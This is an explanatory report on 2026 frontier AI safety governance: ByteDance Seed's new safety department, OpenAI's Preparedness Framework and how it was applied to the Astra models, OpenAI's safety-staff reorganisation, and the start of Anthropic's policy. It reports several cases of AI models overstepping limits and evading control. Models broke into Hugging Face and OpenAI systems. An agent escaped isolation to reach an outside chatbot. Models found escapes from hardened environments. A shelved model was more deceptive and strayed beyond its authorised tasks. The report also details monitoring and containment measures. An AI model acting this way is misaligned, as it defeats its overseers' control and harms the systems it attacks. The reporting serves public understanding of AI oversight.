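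The Paper described Seed as the first Chinese frontier lab with a separate safety and alignment department. Yicai Global and AsiaOne repeated the claim, with attribution. The technology news site DoNews explained the reasoning behind it in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (2026), saying that most Chinese model developers had placed safety and alignment work within their company-wide safety and compliance systems.

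Compliance staff typically check whether a product obeys the law and the company's policies, often when the model is nearly finished, whereas researchers inside the lab can change how the model learns. These researchers are also closer to the people whose work they judge, which has disadvantages.

The claim is weak evidence, though. DoNews wrote that *most* Chinese teams worked in the old way, which allows for exceptions, and it compared Seed with Chinese labs in general without naming any. Testing the claim properly would require knowing where Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot put their alignment researchers and who manages them. A single separate department at one of those labs would refute it. Securities Times also attributed the claim to ByteDance, which benefits from it.

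AsiaOne described Seed's announcement as a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer of a dedicated effort on frontier safety. If such disclosures are rare, a rival could have had a similar department for years without outsiders knowing, which makes it harder to tell whether Seed was the first Chinese lab to have one.

Other Chinese developers were doing some of this work. In October 2026, the month Seed announced its department, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the gain.

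The effect is modest, but Moonshot gave up some performance for it. Filtering also suits the way the company releases models, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on their own computer. A user who does so can switch off a check like the one Zhang and colleagues designed, but can't undo filtering as easily. This is preparedness work, whether or not Moonshot has a dedicated team for it.

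Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, before Seed had its department. Seed has yet to publish one. METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks, none from mainland China, but its count covered commercial developers and so does not conflict with the Shanghai laboratory having one. The laboratory is a counterexample to The Paper's claim only if it has a separate safety department and a research institute counts as a "frontier lab".

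The Paper's claim is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted, and it can be true only in a narrow sense. Seed may be the first leading Chinese model developer to create a separate safety and alignment department inside the lab. But other Chinese organisations had already worked on frontier risks and written rules for them, and ByteDance itself had employed safety researchers for years.

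## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and how it was applied in 2026

Seed has announced a department but no rules for it. OpenAI has had written rules since 2023 and first had to apply the strictest of them in 2026, so outsiders can compare its promises with its actions. The relevant version of its Preparedness Framework is the second, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. On 28 September it was still working on a text to codify its newer practices, which it has since described only in separate posts.

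### Thresholds and what they require

OpenAI closely tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each met the framework's five conditions for close tracking. The severity condition excludes even a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage, if it kills nobody, because OpenAI requires hundreds of billions in damage.

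OpenAI set two thresholds for each ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the work of making a biological threat without human help once connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
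| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

OpenAI can still sell a model that reaches High in any of the three abilities, but it must first meet a set standard of security against theft and intrusion. For biology and hacking, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to customers. For hacking, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. Fifteen months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI explained that a model able to get past its isolation and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

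For all three abilities, the rule at the Critical level is that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025. The framework's appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

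A second list, for research, covers dangers that did not meet the five conditions. These include the ability to undermine safeguards and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI thought its threat models for autonomy were too immature for the main list. However, if a model is already at High or Critical for a tracked ability and also has long-range autonomy, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment.

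OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August and September posts about Astra. The clause is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even "critical risk" models if a rival had already released something similar. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. That change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 grades that decided a release already took protections into account.

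### Who decides

OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains.

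The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. OpenAI wants the recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

As in 2023, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, and the board can reverse that decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also review decisions and demand reports. Members of the group serve one-year terms.

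OpenAI has committed to halting development at the Critical threshold, but one executive has the final say on the judgements that lead to a halt. That executive can also approve changes to the framework after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them. If the executive doesn't think a halt is due, only the board can impose one.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive material, and anyone at the company can report a suspected violation. OpenAI promised to share its reasoning with the public for major releases, but it did not promise to disclose when its leadership had overruled the group.

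### The document for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules. According to CIO Dive, it was responding to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applied relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties.

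OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident as severe harm, so a $10 billion cyberattack would qualify. It also covers more dangers than the Preparedness Framework, including all four CBRN threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. For hacking and biology, the framework grades models in three tiers, and the wording of the top two closely follows the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

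OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. The advisory group, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes to the document. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Irish board and the parent board's safety committee. OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how it decides on releases, so the chief executive still has the final say.

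The May document does not include the requirement to halt at Critical. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and allows continued development to be approved only if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI named this document as the one it uses to comply with California's law, so the explicit promise to halt is probably voluntary.

OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold "out of an abundance of caution", because it could not rule out that it had.

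### July and August: the break-in and the pause

During the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which cites OpenAI's report of 26 August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

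OpenAI was not monitoring that model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff were using and on its main reinforcement-learning runs, which it thought were the riskiest, and did not monitor some other work in which models used tools.

This was not clearly a breach of the 2025 framework. Most of the rules take effect when OpenAI deploys a model. They can also apply to a model in development, but only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk and it picks a point at which to test. GPT‑5.6 Sol was at the High level for hacking, where the safeguards against misbehaviour apply to large-scale internal deployment. A research model in a test environment is arguably not deployed at all. OpenAI could have followed its rules and still had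 the break-in, which is a good argument for changing them.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. The next day it announced a pause in some Astra work. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training, and said it would involve government agencies in the testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

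"Slow" was a fair description of what OpenAI had to do at that point. Under the framework, OpenAI must add safeguards during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and the halt applies once the model has reached it. But if OpenAI had followed the cautious practice it described in May, it would have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed more. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had:

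- paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release;
- kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold;
- left many Astra workloads paused until they could meet the new security standard;
- extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol used tools.

The monitoring starts with detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models. That is a lot for monitoring, though it is not 20% of all OpenAI's computing, as some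 press summaries might suggest.

The company also announced the rewrite, saying it wanted "a broader approach" that extends beyond the current framework and planned to involve outside organisations. At a briefing that day, it said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening as models improve. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its training systems, so the break-in was evidently a large part of the reason for the safeguards.

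### September: a model at Critical

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on this test than GPT‑5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

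The threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few. Either OpenAI had more evidence than it published, or it erred on the side of caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, also found a sharp increase. On its test of finding unknown flaws in real systems, Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite".

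In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later as GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI had already restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement.

This order of events is hard to reconcile with the 2025 framework, in which OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. While OpenAI was still putting stricter controls in place, it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time it called Astra Critical, it considered the safeguards adequate. By OpenAI's public account, it never had a Critical model without the safeguards it thought necessary, so the duty to halt never fully applied.

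OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The rule is meant to prevent development without adequate protection, and OpenAI did stop the work that lacked it. OpenAI also said in its September post that the safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and to catch and contain the model quickly if it acted without permission. Halting work that already met the new controls might also have delayed the safety research, which OpenAI was moving to the new environments first.

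The weakness in this defence is that outsiders have to take the standard on trust. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra, but it had not published a general Critical standard against which anyone could check a particular model. It had said it expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it had not done so. OpenAI also decides when to call a model Critical, and therefore when the duty to halt begins.

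### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI had to stop again within three weeks. On 20 September, an agent on an information-search training task found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. This seems to count as a likely violation of a critical boundary, since the model reached the internet from a closed environment. If so, staff missed the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced in August.

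OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of isolation. This was closer to a full halt than anything it did when it designated Astra, but OpenAI was responding to a containment failure, and no capability threshold was involved.

OpenAI planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September after internal alignment tests. Saachi Jain, who runs safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

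GPT‑6.1 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of a safety test. The 2025 framework would support such a decision, because a model at the Critical level needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and good alignment is one of them. But the framework sets no minimum standard for alignment, so OpenAI applied one that it had not published there and could lower without changing the text.

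OpenAI had called the released model, GPT‑6 Astra, its "most aligned model to date", partly because it never attacked decoys in the test based on the Hugging Face incident. On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results can both be true because they come from different situations. But OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about, so a perfect score was weak evidence about other failures.

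### November: a review before each stage

On 18 November OpenAI described a system of controls that covers much more of a model's life cycle than the 2025 rules do. A model must pass a safety review, which examines both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

- **Research.** OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they generate. A central system called Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
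- **Internal use.** Employees use the model for real work, so it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation can do much less here. OpenAI tests beforehand whether the model evades restrictions and whether its reasoning is easy to monitor.
- **Release.** OpenAI adds further tests, including outside ones for its most capable models, and afterwards investigates suspicious accounts.

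The advisory group may examine decisions at any stage, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The advisory group now also decides whether to publish an incident when employees disagree.

These reviews fill the gap that the July break-in exposed, because a research model now faces strict controls from the start, whether or not anyone has found that it crossed a threshold. OpenAI has also tested the isolation by telling its strongest models to attack the new system. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to find such holes itself, but they are also a reason not to rely on isolation alone.

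The November system is stricter about research than the 2025 framework and vaguer about thresholds. OpenAI explained what it checks at each stage but did not specify any result that would require it to stop. It has also let outside assessors work inside the company, which may partly make up for this.

### December: a test of the rating

OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT‑6.2 Astra, which it launched in November. AISI had tested a pre-release version and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier simulations contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not.

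*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT‑6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

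AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the part of the definition about new attacks on well-defended targets better than the part about flaws in many real systems. The test was somewhat easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, the gap between the two Astra models and GPT‑5.6 Sol is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

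*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI, a government institute, tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure ability, but it does not show whether the safeguards are good enough. The test therefore supports OpenAI's rating, but it is not evidence for or against the decision to release the models, which depended on the safeguards.

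### How far the rules constrained OpenAI

OpenAI says the framework worked. It wrote the rules in 2023, before its models were this dangerous, so that it would have a plan ready. It had followed the same approach in June 2025, when its models neared the High threshold for biology. In August 2026 it acted on a suspicion within a day, told the public, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". This response shows that the framework affected what OpenAI did. In *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, Paganini (2026) described it as the first time an AI lab had publicly slowed a model specifically over cybersecurity.

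Critics have focused on the failures before the pause and on the timing of the rewrite. A company that changes its rules just as they begin to constrain it invites suspicion, even if the changes are improvements. Constantin emphasised that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, and that OpenAI was now rewriting the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company also faced questions about its Preparedness team. The Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI said it still existed.

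Both sides have a point, partly because OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 for different reasons. The pause on 7 August followed directly from the framework. The two-week training pause was at least partly a response to the break-in, the September halt followed an isolation failure, and OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra over alignment concerns. Most of the evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop therefore comes from decisions that the framework's thresholds did not force. This reflects well on the people who made those decisions, but it gives less assurance that their successors would do the same under more commercial pressure.

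The rewrite could reduce that dependence on individuals, but only if it includes a Critical standard that outsiders can read, a rule for models that OpenAI cannot show to be below Critical, and a minimum level of alignment for release. If OpenAI instead drops the duty to halt and reviews each case individually, it will have stricter daily controls than in 2025 but fewer promises that anyone can hold it to.

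## OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation of its safety staff

OpenAI's framework depends on the people who run the tests, write up the results and, sometimes, argue for a delay. In 2026 the company changed many of the people in these roles and the managers they report to, during the same months it first had to apply the framework's strictest rules.

### Heads of Preparedness, 2023 to 2025

Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team for about nine months. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it, a few days before US senators wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about safety. The Information broke the story, and the newsletter Obsolete retold it in April 2025, after Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the role. Candela took over from Madry while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. He led the team for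 about eight months, then announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on an OpenAI healthcare team.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months and was deciding which protections were necessary. The spokesperson also said several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities and others on evaluations or safeguards.

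OpenAI was therefore describing preparedness as distributed work 16 months before the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the team. Whatever happened in July 2026, the team had already lost its leader and had its work distributed at least once before.

Two anonymous former employees described these years bleakly to Obsolete. One said that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The other said they had never been able to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Anonymous accounts don't prove much, but the second suggests that outsiders may struggle to reconstruct how the organisation worked.

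### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI that is smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, the same month that the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024), he said his disagreements with the company had reached a breaking point, and he called for a change of culture.

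OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on the subject, resigned. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff would go.

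Mission alignment was a smaller team that Altman created in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, led it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams early in 2026 and made Achiam "chief futurist". Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles.

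None of these teams did Preparedness's job. Superalignment did long-term research, and the other two were closer to policy, so OpenAI could have dissolved all three and still tested its models thoroughly. The loss of experienced people is a stronger reason for concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. This is one critic's count, and it doesn't include anyone OpenAI hired later.

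### July 2026: safety moves under research

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. Scandinaro was apparently the first person to hold the job alone since Candela left, and kept it for less than six months.

The July departures are easy to confuse because journalists used similar titles for different people. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported on 9 July that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. The executive was almost certainly Achiam. He had told colleagues on 7 July that he would leave later that month, after nearly nine years, according to a Wired report summarised in AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). He did not give one specific reason, and OpenAI did not name a successor.

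Achiam had no team to test models by then, so his exit probably had little direct effect on preparedness. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026) cited analysts who considered the futurist title a demotion presented as a promotion. The article paired his exit with the arrival on 6 July of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a main author of the US government's AI Action Plan. Ball leads a new "strategic futures" team and reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. His team reportedly handles public policy and has a say in the lab's internal governance, including work with the preparedness team on the regulatory limits for models that improve themselves. In early July, OpenAI evidently still expected to have a preparedness team.

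Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was a bigger loss. Wired reported on 10 July that he was leaving and that OpenAI had already merged its safety and research organisations. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists alignment and the preparedness evaluations of dangerous capabilities among his responsibilities. Preparedness staff therefore probably worked under him, or at least closely with him.

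PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relayed the new arrangement from Wired:

- Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, took charge of all the safety teams as vice president of research and safety.
- Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

aidatumpoint pointed out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The managers above the safety staff are therefore also responsible for research that makes the models more capable. Stan counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

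In a memo to staff explaining the merger, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. He added in a statement to Wired that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The merger solves only part of a real problem. If safety staff learn about a new model late because they sit in another organisation, a shared boss can fix that. But if they have too little time to test each model, they need more people, faster tests or a later launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a description the company considered unfair.

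Agarwal, the former chair of the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her departure got less attention than Heidecke's, although her committee handled OpenAI's decisions about catastrophic risk in 2025. The group's terms last one year, so she may have stepped down as chair before she left.

These exits may not all have been protests about safety, since OpenAI was losing executives across the company as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) and Axios together named seven executives outside safety who left or stepped back between April and August, including the chief revenue officer and Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, who had been on leave for health reasons. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Neither Achiam nor Heidecke is on record as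 leaving in protest.

Fortune reported that OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks after Heidecke's exit, so public anger over the break-in did not prompt the merger either.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over individual subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. Other outlets repeated the story on 17 August, including The Next Web, where Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

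OpenAI contradicted the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget apologised for the first version of *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and added that, as it understood the matter, Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness but nothing else about the team had changed. Constantin updated her article and conceded that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

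The two accounts agree that preparedness work continues and that different senior people lead it for different subjects. Neither seems to dispute that Scandinaro was removed as head, though OpenAI's quoted statement doesn't mention him. He reportedly moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team and given the team's duties to other groups, but OpenAI says the team still exists and its subject leaders report directly to the head of safety. Both may well be describing the same organisation chart. If a biology lead and a cybersecurity lead each manage their own people and share only a boss, a spokesperson can call that the Preparedness team, and an employee who used to work for Scandinaro can say that the team is gone.

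OpenAI's own explanations don't settle the question. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quoted Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That sounds like more than the removal of one manager, but Brockman may have meant the whole merger under Glaese, which nobody disputes. According to Engadget, OpenAI also described the change as streamlining before its share sale. The two aims are compatible, but a company that wanted only to save money would have every incentive to mention integration too.

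Several kinds of evidence would settle the matter:

- **Staff lists from June and August.** They would show who managed the people testing for biological and hacking dangers before the change, and who manages them now. If most of them moved into teams with other main duties, the Financial Times was right in substance. If they still work together and only their head has gone, OpenAI was.
- **The internal announcement.** OpenAI must have told the staff something at the end of July. A memo that announced the end of the team would be hard to explain away.
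- **Budget and computing.** A team usually has resources of its own. If each subject leader now has to ask a different manager for computing time, little of the old team is left except its name.
- **A successor to Scandinaro.** OpenAI could name a new head, or remove the post from its May document for regulators.

Employees could also speak on the record. Since November OpenAI has had outside assessors from four organisations working on its premises, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists discussions with employees among its protocols. The assessors are better placed than journalists to find out who manages whom, but they may never report it, because their assignment is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

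OpenAI removed the one person whose whole job was preparedness and hasn't publicly replaced him, but the public evidence doesn't show that it disbanded the team. Jain now oversees all the preparedness subjects, but she also runs the rest of safety. The lack of a full-time lead matters because a model's hacking ability can undermine the protections against other dangers, as OpenAI has warned, and a biology specialist can't be expected to catch that alone.

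### Integration or demotion

Brockman and Chen both argued, in effect, that safety staff who work beside the model builders hear about problems sooner and can change a model while it is still in training. Brockman said OpenAI's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards. That is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's models had broken into another company that summer.

Critics thought safety was losing its independence under the same changes. In the title of its article, aidatumpoint complains that the safety function's new boss "does not report to safety". The author thought the reporting structure was the real problem, and that it hardly mattered whether Heidecke was the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. Gizmodo focused more on the departures, describing the series of dissolved teams and resignations that led up to Heidecke's. Before OpenAI's denial, Constantin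 objected that no single team now had a complete view.

Some employees were also worried. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball", according to Calcalist. Wired, according to Axios, described a messy reorganisation of the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models, just as those models were escaping from their test environments. Changing managers in July was bad timing, even if the new structure is better.

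OpenAI's later actions don't fully support either side. The merged organisation was in place when the company slowed work on Astra in August and shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra in September, a decision that Jain explained publicly. So safety staff under research managers did not lose all their influence. But OpenAI hasn't said who decided to shelve the model or whether anyone in research resisted. A disagreement between Jain and Chen just before an important launch would be a harder test of that influence, but outsiders might never hear of one.

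The Safety Advisory Group provides partial protection because its recommendations go to the chief executive or his delegate, so a warning doesn't have to go through Glaese and Chen. But the staff who run the tests and write the reports for the group still have managers in research, who can affect their promotions and workloads.

### Who was responsible by December 2026

David Robinson, who had previously led transparency work on the safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after OpenAI ended its September halt in training. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush between launches left too little room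 for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than most because his job was writing about safety tests and he made the criticism under his own name. But it is only loosely connected to the July reorganisation. He blamed the company's culture and thought AI labs should work as rigorously as a nuclear plant. If he is right, moving safety teams in or out of research will not do much by itself.

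OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced another change to its safety leadership structure between August and early December.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Final decision on a release | Sam Altman or a delegate; the board can reverse it |
| Research, including the safety teams | Mark Chen |
| Research and safety, under Chen | Mia Glaese, since July 2026 |
| Safety systems, under Glaese | Saachi Jain, since July 2026 |
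| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, under Jain | One or more leaders for each subject, whom OpenAI did not name in its August statement |
| Head of preparedness | Apparently nobody since about the end of July |
| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Not public; Sandhini Agarwal held the post in 2025 |
| Chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, appointed in September 2024 |
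| Strategic futures, under Jason Kwon | Dean Ball, since July 2026 |

In July, Jain was the "interim" head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. In its August statement, the company called her "our head of safety" and did not mention an interim role. She may have got the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, and OpenAI has not publicly announced a replacement.

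Responsibility for self-improving AI is the least clear. OpenAI says someone under Jain leads this subject, Scandinaro reportedly studies its implications, and Ball's team reportedly works on where regulators might set limits. Scandinaro may be the leader under Jain, in which case he went from overseeing all of preparedness to overseeing one part of it. If he isn't, at least three people share responsibility for one of the framework's three tracked dangers, and it isn't public which of them would have to warn about it.

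## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the teams that apply it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doesn't have a preparedness department. It does the same work under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it issued five versions of that policy between February and July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

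### Four thresholds

The policy has four capability thresholds.

- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The test is still significant help to people with a basic technical background, as in 2025, but it no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **New chemical or biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use a model in place of the rare specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom it would otherwise need to develop a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse.
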